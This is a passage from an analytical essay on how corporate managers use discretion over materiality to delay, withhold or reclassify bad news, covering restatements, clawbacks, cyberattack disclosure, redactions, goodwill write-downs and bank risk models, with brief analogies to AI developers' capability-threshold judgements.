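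According to *Materiality Thresholds* (Paik, Chung and colleagues, 2021), the sizes of the restated errors formed a rough bell curve around 5% of earnings. About a third were below 5%, so many managers restated errors that the rule of thumb would have let them treat as immaterial. This is good evidence that managers often follow the guidance. However, the SEC had already publicised the problem and well-known companies were admitting to it, so a restatement was probably less embarrassing than usual.

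Managers also seemed to copy each other, since how a company corrected its error depended heavily on what other firms had already done. A manager might reasonably learn from how others had handled the same problem, or might find it safer to do what they did. Acito and colleagues found no sign that companies timed their announcements strategically, and clerical considerations explained the timing better.

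### Revisions that look material

Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, looked for errors that companies had revised but perhaps should have restated. She checked revisions against the SEC's guidance and common accounting benchmarks, and called a revision "suspect" if the error met at least one criterion for materiality. She found that 29% of revisions were suspect.

*Revisions Versus Restatements* (2017), her dissertation and an earlier version of the study, shows how such checks work. She collected 1,237 revisions and 1,239 restatements that companies filed between August 2004 and December 2015. An error met a numerical criterion if it exceeded both 5% of a year's pre-tax income and 1% of that year's revenue, or if its accumulated effect exceeded 2% of the company's assets. For the qualitative criteria, she used several factors from the SEC's 1999 bulletin, such as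 whether correcting the error changed a company's record of meeting or missing analysts' forecasts. She also checked whether the error affected a "core account", meaning a key type of revenue or expense. In this version, 38% of revisions and 85% of restatements met at least one criterion.

The share of suspect revisions depends heavily on the criteria. In the dissertation, 24% of revisions affected a core account and 11% changed whether the company met a forecast, but only 6% exceeded the annual numerical limit and 3% exceeded the accumulated limit. Even a trivial error in revenue would count as suspect, because revenue is a core account. Thompson's figure for the suspect share was 45% in a 2019 summary, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, and about a third in another version from the same year. In addition, 15% of the restatements met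 none of the benchmarks, so the benchmarks omit some things that managers consider important. The 29% is best read as the share of revisions that warrant closer review, some of which will turn out to be sound.

Managers' pay gives stronger evidence of opportunism. A clawback lets a company take back bonuses it paid on the basis of wrong accounts. In the years Thompson studied, clawback policies generally applied to restatements but not to revisions, so executives could protect their pay by judging an error immaterial. Thompson found that suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when managers faced a clawback. The pattern was especially clear when executives had the most to lose, either because the company could recover pay without proving misconduct or because the correction significantly reduced past profits.

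The raw difference was much larger. In her 2019 summary, Thompson reported that companies with clawbacks used revisions for 70.1% of errors that met a criterion, compared with 26.8% at companies without clawbacks. Some of this gap may be coincidental, because clawbacks and revisions both became more common over the period. The association remained in Thompson's dissertation after she accounted for year and industry.

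Companies that chose to adopt clawbacks may also have had better accountants, and so made milder errors than the benchmarks suggest. Thompson replies that clawbacks mattered more for errors that met a qualitative criterion but no numerical one, where managers have the most room for judgment. If managers were only conveying that an error was mild, their pay should not have made this difference. She also cites a 2015 experiment by Pyzoha, in which executives facing a large clawback were less likely to agree to a restatement proposed by a lower-quality auditor. The experiment avoids the problem of companies choosing their own clawback policies, although its participants had no real bonus at risk.

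Investors reacted slowly to suspect revisions. In the dissertation, after adjusting for market movements, the share price barely moved in the three days around the announcement but fell by 1.6% over about a month. After restatements that met a criterion, it fell by 3.2% within three days and 3.8% over the month. Thompson still found a stronger reaction to restatements after adjusting for the errors' size and nature, but in her 2019 version this adjustment eliminated the difference. It is therefore unclear whether a revision protects a company's share price, though its benefit to executives under the old clawback policies is clearer.

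### How managers defend their judgment

The SEC sometimes asks a company to explain why it judged an error immaterial, and later publishes the correspondence. Acito and colleagues (2019) started with 2,748 revisions and catch-up entries from 2009 to 2015. The SEC had requested an analysis for 116 of them (4.2%), and they could read 108 of the replies. The SEC was more likely to ask about large errors and those involving several problems.

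In half of the replies that compared the error with earnings, companies acknowledged that it had distorted at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more. In three quarters, they acknowledged a distortion of at least 7.9%. These figures overstate what companies usually treat as immaterial, because the SEC asked about the harder cases, but they show that the 5% rule is more flexible in practice than audit firms' manuals suggest.

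Companies often argue that an error is immaterial because earnings were abnormally low. If a company normally earns $100 million but makes only $2 million in a bad year, a $1 million error is 50% of that year's profit but 1% of a normal year's. The SEC accepts that profits close to zero can make a small error look large. Acito and colleagues found that low or near-zero earnings could account for about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. For the rest, companies argued, for example, that the error had little effect on the measures investors follow, or that the share price had not moved when they disclosed it.

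The managers were fairly candid about the numbers. They were no more likely to omit the periods with the largest errors than other periods. But in 69 cases they claimed that a figure such as earnings was abnormally low. The researchers found 17% to 26% of these claims doubtful, depending on which other periods the figure was compared with. The SEC did not challenge any of them. An AI developer can similarly dismiss a high test score as unrepresentative. The developer may be right, but outsiders would need scores from other tests and earlier models to check.

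The SEC challenged 17 of the 108 explanations. It wanted more detail in ten cases and openly disagreed with the company in seven. Only one of those seven disagreements ended with the company filing the public warning that accompanies a restatement. Another company refused to file the warning and labelled its accounts "revised", and the SEC took no further action.

The SEC was more likely to challenge a company that admitted that one of the qualitative factors in the SEC's guidance counted against it. This pattern is tentative because there were only 17 challenges, but companies could learn from it to leave out unfavourable factors. Nearly a third of the replies mentioned some of the factors but not whether the item could be measured precisely, a factor that often points towards materiality. The SEC may have deferred to managers because it agreed with them, because it was lax, or because it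 did not want minor restatements to confuse investors.

By 2022, the SEC's accounting staff seemed more sceptical of companies' materiality judgements. Munter wrote that some analyses appeared biased towards finding an error immaterial, and that pressures such as clawbacks could be a cause. He rejected arguments that old accounts no longer matter to investors, that an error is immaterial because other companies made it too, and that one error can make another immaterial by offsetting it. He also thought that the larger an error was, the harder it was for qualitative factors to make it immaterial.

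### Do immaterial errors predict material ones?

In *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021) found that companies that corrected errors their managers had judged immaterial were later more likely to report further errors, both immaterial and material. These companies were also more likely to disclose material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in financial controls, and to receive letters from the SEC. Share prices fell modestly when companies announced the corrections, and fell more when a correction reduced income or involved several problems.

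The study covers 3,559 corrections between October 2008 and December 2015, according to the Eller College of Management's summary (2021). Over that period, the frequency of immaterial corrections rose from 4% to more than 10%, while that of material corrections fell from 3.2% to 1.5%. Choudhary considers immaterial errors at least as good an indicator of reporting problems as restatements.

These results don't show that managers mislabelled the errors. A company with careless bookkeeping may make a small mistake one year and a large one the next, and judge both correctly. The opposite trends in the two kinds of correction could also mean that companies were catching mistakes before they grew. But according to Audit Analytics' *Literature Review*, an earlier version of the study found that some errors managers called immaterial were larger than some they called material. Qualitative factors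 or bias could explain this.

Accounting errors below the materiality threshold are worth knowing about for people outside the company. The same may be true of AI models that a developer has judged to be just below a capability threshold.

### How much of the evidence is opportunism?

Most revisions look like ordinary compliance. By Thompson's published count, 71% met no criterion for materiality. Her dissertation also discusses a 2015 study by Tan and Young, who found that companies making revisions were more profitable and better governed than those making restatements, and concluded that managers were acting in good faith. With bad years excluded, errors in the wider database that Acito and colleagues used exceeded 5% of earnings in only 12.2% of the past years that companies revised and 1.9% of the years in which they made catch-up entries.

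The remaining 29% of revisions are open to dispute, and Thompson's clawback result gives a rough estimate of how many reflect self-interest. If "15% to 29% more likely" means a relative increase, then for every 100 suspect revisions that companies with clawbacks would have made anyway, the threat to executives' pay added 15 to 29. These additions make up 13% to 22% of the companies' suspect revisions or, assuming that 29% of their revisions are suspect, about 4% to 7% of all their revisions. If it means percentage points added to the 26.8% rate she reported for companies without clawbacks, the threat accounts for between a third and a half of their suspect revisions, or about 10% to 15% of all their revisions.

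On these assumptions, 14% to 25% of revisions at companies with clawbacks are suspect for some other reason. Some probably reflect sound qualitative judgments, and others are probably suspect only because Thompson's criteria are broad. Managers may also have wanted to protect the share price or their own reputations, motives the estimate does not include.

Some managers disclose changes that look too small to be material. Paik and colleagues examined 4,335 disclosures of changes in accounting estimates, such as how long a machine will last or how many customers will pay their bills. Companies have to disclose these changes only if they are material, but about 60% of those disclosed were below the usual numerical thresholds. Qualitative factors may have made some of them important, and some companies may have wanted to be open. Changing an estimate is also less embarrassing than admitting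 a past mistake, and more of these changes raised income than lowered it. Managers seem readier to disclose small items when doing so does them little harm.

### The SEC's clawback rule

In 2010, Congress required the SEC to make listed companies recover executives' pay after an accounting restatement. The SEC adopted the final rule in October 2022 by three votes to two, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) requires companies to recover the excess incentive pay that executives received in the preceding three years, even if the executives were not at fault.

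The rule covers revisions as well as restatements. Commissioner Lizarraga (2022) argued that this closed a potential loophole, citing evidence that managers might reclassify restatements as revisions. Commissioner Peirce (2022) objected that the law did not require the SEC to include revisions, and that companies might have to analyse errors that had not affected anyone's pay.

Executives can therefore no longer protect their pay by choosing a revision over a restatement. They may still have a reason to prefer a catch-up entry. Companies must now tick a box on their annual report when it corrects an earlier error, but the National Law Review notes that the requirement does not cover catch-up entries. If clawbacks were causing suspect revisions, companies that already had clawbacks should now make fewer such revisions, and perhaps more catch-up entries.

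The first evidence on the SEC's clawback rule shows how companies prepared for it. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger compared companies that had to adopt clawbacks with those that had already done so voluntarily (Richter, 2025, *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*). Using data from 2019 to 2024, they found that the newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and released their earnings sooner, but did not raise chief executives' pay to compensate for the risk. Share prices of affected firms rose 1% to 2% around key SEC announcements about the rule, according to the Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025).

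More accountants could reduce errors, which would be better than labeling errors more accurately. But they often take years to surface, so Schonberger expects that the rule's full effect on misreporting will not be clear for some time.

Companies have recovered little money so far. Gallagher's *Compensation clawback rules* reports that 50 companies disclosed in the first half of 2025 that they had analysed whether they needed to recover pay, but only six disclosed a clawback. One was the retailer Macy's, which recovered $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. Managers must now also judge whether an error affected anyone's bonus, and they can conclude that it did not even when the company corrects the error. In the third quarter of 2025, 16 of the 22 companies in the National Law Review's count did not tick the box for reporting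 a recovery analysis.

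## How firms delay, withhold and redact unfavourable information

Unlike corrected accounting errors, bad news that managers never report leaves no public record of what they decided. Researchers have to infer withholding from how share prices move when news finally comes out, from patterns of silence, or from cases where someone else reveals what the company knew.

### Larger price falls after bad news

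In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki used share prices to look for signs that managers delay bad news. Suppose a company learns five pieces of bad news over a year, each worth 1% of its share price. If managers disclose each piece as it arrives, the price falls by 1% five times. If they hold the news back until they can't hide it any longer, the price falls by 5% at once. When managers leak good news early, the price has already risen by the time of the announcement, so it reacts less. Larger reactions to bad news than to good news therefore suggest that managers delay bad news more than good news.

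Kothari and his co-authors found this difference in reactions to dividend changes and to managers' earnings forecasts, and concluded that managers delay bad news on average. They also tested and rejected four competing explanations, according to *The Effect of News*, an unsigned review from NYCU, a Taiwanese university. The difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a 2000 rule that stopped American companies from telling favoured analysts and investors important news before everyone else.

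A change in the law is good evidence that managers' behaviour matters, since investors' psychology presumably stayed the same. But it is better evidence that managers leaked good news than that they withheld bad news. Once companies could no longer leak good news, more of it would reach the market on announcement day, so the difference would shrink even if managers withheld bad news for as long as before.

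Investors' behaviour can also make share prices react more to bad news than to good news, even when firms don't delay the bad news. Michel (2014), in *Stock Market Overreaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that share prices fell by an abnormal 5.9% around disappointing forecasts and then recovered 1.9% over two months. By that measure, about a third of the initial fall was overreaction. Investors may also discount good news they don't trust. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that a forecast's likely bias affected the market's immediate response to good news but not to bad news.

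Other studies reach a similar conclusion with different methods. *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) used short selling to estimate how much private bad news managers had. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Companies with unexplained high levels of short selling disclosed less bad news. The method assumes that short sellers have some idea of what managers know, which the researchers tested in several ways. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* (Cheng, Cho and Kim) found that managers who wait longer for their share awards are more forthcoming with bad news. These managers gain less from keeping this year's share price high, so the result fits deliberate delay better than a quirk of investors.

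### How often managers withhold a forecast

To measure how often managers delay bad news, researchers need to know how often silent managers have information to disclose. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated this from annual earnings forecasts, which are voluntary. They fitted a version of Dye's model, where investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In their version, managers decide each year whether to disclose, and a manager who is informed one year is likely to be informed the next.

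Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that something other than strategy prevents managers from forecasting 35% of the time, and that managers who could forecast withheld the forecast 17% of the time. In 100 company-years, managers would be unable to forecast in 35, issue a forecast in 54 and withhold one in 11. Those 11 are 24% of the 46 years without a forecast, which is the share they report.

The even-spread example used earlier to explain Dye's model predicts much more concealment. When 65% of managers are informed, it predicts that 37% of the informed managers stay silent, over twice the estimate. Part of the gap comes from the assumed spread of values, but it also matters that managers make this choice every year, because one who forecast last year and says nothing this year looks suspicious. The researchers estimate that investors' increased scepticism cuts strategic withholding by a third.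 They also find that withholding raises investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%.

No one observed these hidden forecasts, so the estimates depend on the model. In an earlier version that used quarterly forecasts, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic put withholding at between 4.3% and 20.7%. They could also reject strategic reporting for between a third and two thirds of firms. So most managers who could forecast probably do, and many who stay silent have an innocent reason. But the estimates cover ordinary annual earnings, and managers have much stronger reasons to hide a rare disaster.

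### Why bad news arrives in clusters

Managers who withhold bad news have to choose when to release it. Jung and Kwon found that bad news from outside can prompt a silent manager to speak. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer found that this does not fully explain why announcements cluster in bad times.

In the earlier example, firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and informed firms worth less than 1/3 stay silent. If a recession lowers every firm's value by 0.2, investors mark down silent firms by 0.2 as well. The cutoff for disclosing then falls by as much as the firms' values, so the same firms stay silent. In the model, bad market news doesn't change the rate of disclosure if firms had no chance to disclose before it arrived.

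The result changes when managers can disclose before other news arrives. Suppose a manager knows that her company is worth 50, and investors value it at 48 while she is silent. Industry news due next month is equally likely to move the price to 55 or 41 if she stays silent. If she publishes now, the price will be 50 whatever the industry news. If she waits, she can stay silent after good news and keep the price of 55, or publish after bad news and get 50, for an average of 52.5. Waiting leaves the price at 48 instead of 50 for a month, but she may well decide to wait.

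When bad industry news arrives, some managers who have been waiting to disclose therefore publish at once. Good industry news gives them a reason to keep quiet for longer. Acharya and colleagues also predict that voluntary announcements will stop just before expected public news. Their model explains why bad news clusters and good news does not. If companies all learned their news at the same time, both would cluster.

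Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, studied when companies warn that their earnings will disappoint. They used a duration model, which estimates how the chance of a warning changes from day to day as events unfold. Warnings clustered within industries and came sooner when market conditions were poor, but good news did not cluster in this way. Tse and Tucker suggest that managers warn soon after competitors to seem less responsible for the shortfall. But managers waiting for industry news would also warn after a competitor, so the clustering alone can't show which motive matters more.

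Managers also choose what time of day to release bad news. Segal studied Form 8-K, which American companies use to report important events between their regular reports, and found that companies tended to report negative news after trading hours. Publicly traded firms were more likely to bundle it with other news. Investors did not appear to overlook the news as a result. This kind of timing probably does outsiders little harm compared with months of silence.

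### Cyberattacks that outsiders revealed

Cyberattacks give researchers a rare chance to see what companies tried to hide, because third parties sometimes discover the breach or the hackers publish what they stole. Researchers can often find out when the company first knew. Target, the American retailer, suffered a breach of 40 million customers' payment cards in November 2013 and told investors only about three weeks later, after third parties had discovered it.

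Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyber-attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they hid (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Their sample contained 276 attacks on 156 public companies between 2010 and 2015, of which the companies disclosed 143 themselves. The researchers counted 47 as withheld because the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing before an outsider revealed it. In the other 86 cases, an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial.

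Share prices fell by an average of only 0.3% within three trading days after companies disclosed an attack, and 0.7% within about a month. When outsiders revealed an attack that a company had withheld, prices fell by 1.5% and 3.6% over the same periods. Across the two groups, 32 companies later gave figures for the damage, which averaged 1.8% of the company's market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones. With so few companies, this difference could be due to chance.

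The researchers used these price falls to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers speak. At the cutoff in Dye's model, the loss from disclosing equals the discount that investors already apply to a silent company. That discount is the probability *π* that the company is hiding an attack, times the average loss *L* from hidden attacks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cutoff, the cutoff is twice their average, *D*. Therefore

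*π* = 2*D*/*L* = (2 × 0.72)/3.56 ≈ 0.40.

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already see at least a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure is rough, partly because some of the price fall after an exposed attack comes from investors punishing the secrecy. Using the companies' own damage figures instead gives 69%. The calculation also assumes that the hidden attacks outsiders discover are typical of all hidden attacks. Large thefts are probably easier to discover, because stolen card numbers turn up for sale and customers complain, so the average hidden attack may be milder than the discovered ones.

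Companies that withheld information about attacks had fewer analysts following them, about 10 on average compared with 14. They had also reported more material weaknesses in their financial controls over the previous five years, on average 0.66 compared with 0.08. Companies with poor controls therefore seem more likely to conceal attacks, although a badly run company may also be slow to work out what happened.

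Share prices rose by an insignificant 0.27% after outsiders revealed the 86 attacks that companies had called immaterial, so investors seem to have agreed with the companies. But the companies had not announced these attacks first either. Combining them with the 47 withheld attacks gives an average fall of 0.34% within three days, almost exactly the same as for disclosed attacks. Many of the undisclosed attacks were trivial and companies had no duty to report them, while a minority were costly.

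Frank Heitzman, Charles Wasley and Jerold Zimmerman showed in 2010 why researchers need to separate required disclosures from voluntary ones. Many studies treat a disclosure as the manager's free choice, when the law may have required it because the information was material. Companies had to report their advertising spending, for example, only if the amount was material. In a hypothetical case, two industries have 100 companies each. Every company with material advertising spending reports it, and so does half of the rest. If the spending is material for 80 companies in the first industry and 40 in the second, then 90 and 70 companies will report it. A researcher who ignores materiality may conclude that something about the second industry, such as fiercer competition, makes its managers more secretive, even though managers in both industries behave identically.

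Amir, Levi and Livne avoid this mistake by setting aside immaterial attacks, but they rely mostly on the companies to say which attacks were immaterial. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies most often say they didn't disclose an attack because it was immaterial, but the true reason is probably fear of the lawsuits that almost always follow. The flat share prices suggest that most claims of immateriality in this sample were fair. But companies made these claims after an outsider had revealed the attack, when a false claim would have been easier to catch.

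Stricter rules seem to reduce withholding somewhat. About half of American states require companies to notify the state's attorney general of certain breaches, whether or not they matter to investors. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because the first figure represents only about six attacks and notification laws generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded on withheld attacks before the news came out, and did so less when state law clearly required a report, which left managers less discretion over disclosure.

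### The SEC's four-day rule

The SEC had advised companies since 2011 to disclose material cyberattacks, but it set no specific deadline. In July 2023 it adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires a company to report a cyber incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material effects. Companies began to comply that December.

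The four business days start when the company judges the incident material, not when the attack occurs or the company discovers it. Suppose a company finds an intruder on Monday 3 March and concludes on Friday 11 April, after investigating, that the incident is material. Its report is due on Thursday 17 April, 45 days after the discovery. If it concludes that the incident is immaterial, no report is due, and investors may never learn that managers made a judgment.

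The SEC saw this problem and required companies to make the determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Its examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting past the time normally needed to gather its members, and changing internal procedures to extend the time for assessing incidents. A company does not have to know the incident's full effects before it decides. If some of the required information is missing, it reports what it has and files an amendment later. The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

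These provisions make it harder to delay a decision openly, but they do less to prevent a quick, wrong one. A company that spends three days on an assessment and calls the incident immaterial has met every deadline. To challenge it, the SEC would have to learn of the incident and then show that the judgment was unreasonable, and the companies that replied to its letters about accounting errors usually won that argument. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model also starts with the company's own determination, but the SEC's rule limits how long a company can take to reach one.

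Many companies responded to the new rule by reporting early. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that hackers backed by a foreign state had read some employees' email, but said it had not determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. UnitedHealth did much the same a month later, after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. If UnitedHealth had waited for proof of materiality, it would have left investors uninformed about one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record, which eventually cost the company more than $2 billion.

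These filings resemble precautionary designations. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' filings, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and to report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary section of the same form. He worried that investors otherwise couldn't tell which incidents mattered. Companies then used Item 8.01 more. A company can now announce an attack promptly, say that it is still assessing materiality, and attract less attention than it would under Item 1.05.

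The law firm Paul Hastings examined the reports from roughly the rule's first year. Companies filed more than three quarters of them within eight days of discovering the incident, but fewer than one in ten reports described a material impact. The rule seems to have made companies announce incidents quickly without making them say much about the consequences. Filings don't show how many serious incidents companies kept to themselves, and the outsiders who exposed the attacks of 2010 to 2015 may take years to expose more recent ones.

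The rule's future is uncertain. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. They argue that public reports conflict with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure, that the delay provision is too narrow and complicated to help during an investigation, and that companies struggle to distinguish required reports from voluntary ones. The last complaint arises partly because the rule depends on judgment. According to LexBlog, two SEC commissioners had raised similar objections earlier. RANE, a risk consultancy, expects that weaker enforcement would relieve companies but might lead some to spend less on security.

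### Redacted contracts

A company can also publish a document and black out part of it. American public companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, but they may remove details that would help competitors, such as the price a supplier charges. Until 2019, they generally had to ask the SEC for permission first. Now they can usually decide for themselves what to remove, and SEC staff may ask to see the missing text afterwards.

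In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, firms withhold information because disclosing it would help their competitors. He and Joseph Weber tested this idea in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006). As the idea predicts, companies redacted more where competition was intense, and less when they needed investors' money and so had to avoid seeming secretive. The shares of companies that redacted also became more expensive to trade, because traders demanded more protection against dealing with someone better informed.

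In *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson found that nearly 40% of the companies they studied redacted something from their filings when first selling shares to the public. Those that did tended to have secrets worth protecting, and they sold their shares at a larger discount to the price at which the shares then traded. The owners therefore gave up money to keep the information private, plausibly because it was valuable.

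Investors pay less both when they know less about a company and when they suspect bad news, so a discount does not prove that the redacted information was harmless. A company with something to hide may accept a moderate discount to avoid a larger one. Its later results are better evidence. If companies that redacted do as well as similar companies over the following years, their discount probably reflected uncertainty. Repeated disappointing results would suggest that they had redacted bad news.

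Even a good statistical test can only show which motive is more common, because the same redaction can both protect commercial information and hide bad news. Suppose a small drug company licenses its main product to a larger one for an unusually low royalty. Publishing the rate would encourage future partners to demand the same terms, a real proprietary cost, and would also show investors that the company had made a poor deal. The SEC screened the redactions in both studies, at least in principle, so the studies may understate how often companies conceal bad news when they decide for themselves what to remove. Someone who reads only the public version, whether of a licence agreement or of METR's redacted 2026 assessment of Anthropic, can't settle which motive explains a particular redaction, because that requires a reader who has seen the full text and has no stake in keeping it private.

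## What happens when a self-assessment triggers a cost: goodwill and bank risk models

An AI developer that decides a model has crossed a capability threshold usually has to pay for safeguards or delay a release. Accounting errors and cyberattacks are imperfect precedents, because a company that judges one to be material mainly has to tell investors. Two other self-assessments are closer precedents. Companies that have bought other businesses must estimate whether those businesses have lost value and deduct any loss from their profits. Large banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and these estimates determine how much of the lending shareholders have to fund.

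### What goodwill is and how companies test it

A company that buys another usually pays more than the target's separate assets are worth. Suppose it pays $100 million for a business whose buildings, patents and other assets, minus its debts, are worth $60 million. The buyer records the other $40 million as an asset called goodwill, which represents the extra profits it expects from the purchase. Huber and McClure (2025), in *Accounting for Goodwill*, note that goodwill makes up a significant part of the price in mergers.

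In 2001 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, ended the practice of writing off goodwill in regular instalments. Companies now test goodwill periodically and reduce it only if they estimate that it is worth less than the accounts show. This reduction is called an impairment or a write-down. The board expected managers to use these estimates to convey what they privately knew about the business's prospects.

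Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, describe the test as it worked in its early years. Suppose that the business in the example now stands in the accounts at $95 million, including the $40 million of goodwill. Managers first estimate what the whole business is worth. They expect it to generate $6 million of cash next year, and they discount future cash at 9% a year. If they forecast that the cash will grow by 3% a year forever, the business is worth

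$6 million / (0.09 − 0.03) = $100 million.

That is more than $95 million, so the test ends without a write-down. If they forecast growth of 2%, the business is worth only about $86 million, and they go on to a second step, in which they subtract the value of the other assets, say $55 million. That leaves $31 million for the goodwill, and they write off the $9 million shortfall. Whether the company reports a loss therefore depends on one percentage point in a forecast with no end date.

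Nobody can check that forecast when managers make it, and it is hard to check afterwards. The value of goodwill depends partly on what managers will do, so a manager whose forecast fails can blame the economy, and it would be hard to prove otherwise in court. Managers also decide how to divide goodwill among the company's units after a purchase. If they assign it to a unit that was already growing, that growth can hide a loss of value in the business they bought.

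### Companies whose share prices implied a write-down

Ramanna and Watts looked for companies whose goodwill had probably lost value, choosing those whose market value was below the net assets in their accounts at the end of two consecutive years. They found 124 such cases in data from 2003 to 2006. In 86 of them (69%), the company recorded no goodwill write-down in the second year. They would have expected a percentage closer to zero if managers had applied the rule as the board predicted.

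The managers who avoided write-downs don't seem to have been better informed than investors. If they had privately expected a recovery, they would have had good reason to buy shares, either for themselves or through the company. But insiders were net buyers at 22% of the companies without a write-down and 18% of those with one, and 24% of the companies in each group were net buyers of their own shares. Neither comparison was statistically significant. Over the following year, the median share price rose 12.4% at companies without a write-down and 13.3% at the others, although share returns were available for only 96 companies, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

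Companies without a write-down more often had loan terms that a write-down could cause them to breach (78% compared with 63%). They were also more likely to have paid the chief executive a cash bonus (57% compared with 39%). Both differences are only weakly significant, and both incentives predicted write-downs in only some of the fuller models. The bonus result is also ambiguous because avoiding a write-down raises profits, which may be why the executive received a bonus.

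The result for chief executives' time in office is more consistent, as companies with longer-serving chief executives recorded smaller write-downs in every version of the analysis. These executives were more likely to have made the purchase themselves, so a write-down would have reflected on their own judgment. A chief executive who backed the development of an AI model is in a similar position when deciding whether it is too dangerous to release.

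Write-downs were also smaller at companies whose other assets were hard to value. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difficulty was associated with write-downs that were smaller by about 11% of recorded goodwill. Managers with more discretion seem to have used it to report smaller write-downs.

### Share prices as a benchmark

A low share price is an imperfect sign that goodwill has lost value. Investors can be too pessimistic, and accounting rules can leave other assets recorded above their market value. For example, a company writes down a factory only if the total undiscounted cash it expects from the factory is less than the recorded value. A factory expected to generate $11 million a year for ten years, or $110 million in total, can stay recorded at $100 million, although at a 9% discount rate it is worth only about $71 million. A company with many such factories could be worth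 less than its accounts show even if its goodwill is sound. Requiring two years of low prices makes such cases less likely but doesn't exclude them.

Goodwill may also belong to a healthy unit of an otherwise struggling company. Ramanna and Watts partly address this objection by looking at companies with a single business segment, but one segment can still contain several units. Of those 52 companies, 36 (again 69%) recorded no write-down.

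The sample is also unusual. Its median company had $210 million in assets, and within a year 14.5% of the companies had been bought and another 14.5% had left the stock exchange. Among companies generally, most write-downs happen where the share price is above the accounting value, so managers also respond to evidence other than a low share price. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary companies avoid a write-down they should take.

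Research on delay relies less on share prices. Li and Sloan (2017), in *Has goodwill accounting gone bad?*, found that the 2001 rule led to relatively inflated goodwill and late write-downs. In an earlier draft, summarised in Alpha Architect's *Have Goodwill Accounting Gone Bad?* (2011), they reported that write-downs came at least two years after operating performance and share returns had worsened. Investors did not seem to fully anticipate them. If a developer made a threshold determination two years late, it would probably have already replaced the model.

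Inflated goodwill does not seem to build up indefinitely. Beatty, Liao and Weber (2025), in *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?*, compared the growth of goodwill with that of other acquired intangible assets, such as patents. Concern about runaway inflation of goodwill had led standard-setters to reconsider the rule, but the paper found no evidence of it between 2010 and 2020. These results are compatible with Li and Sloan's, since a write-down that arrives two years late leaves goodwill too high only for those two years.

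### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other borrowing. The rest comes from shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Regulators set the minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, nearly all corporate loans had the same weight, 100%. A loan to a shaky company required no more capital than a loan to a safe one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to lend to riskier companies.

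The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. In an example from Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the weight of an average loan from 90% to 75%. With $1 billion of such loans and a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs

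- $1 billion × 0.90 × 0.08 = $72 million at the higher estimate, and
- $1 billion × 0.75 × 0.08 = $60 million at the lower one.

The lower estimate reduces required capital by a sixth, even if the borrowers are no less likely to default.

A supervisor would need a lot of data to notice that the bank's estimate of 0.8% is too low. If the bank has 100 such borrowers, and each really has a 1.5% chance of defaulting in a year, independently of the others, then at most one will default in 56% of years, which is consistent with the bank's estimate. With 10,000 borrowers, the supervisor would expect 80 defaults and see about 150.

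### German banks' estimates for the same companies

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's gradual introduction of the new approach to test whether banks' estimates changed when their capital requirements depended on them. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose to use models, and supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. While a portfolio awaited approval, its loans kept the standard weight, but the bank still reported default estimates for them. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default, with the estimate affecting capital requirements at only one of them.

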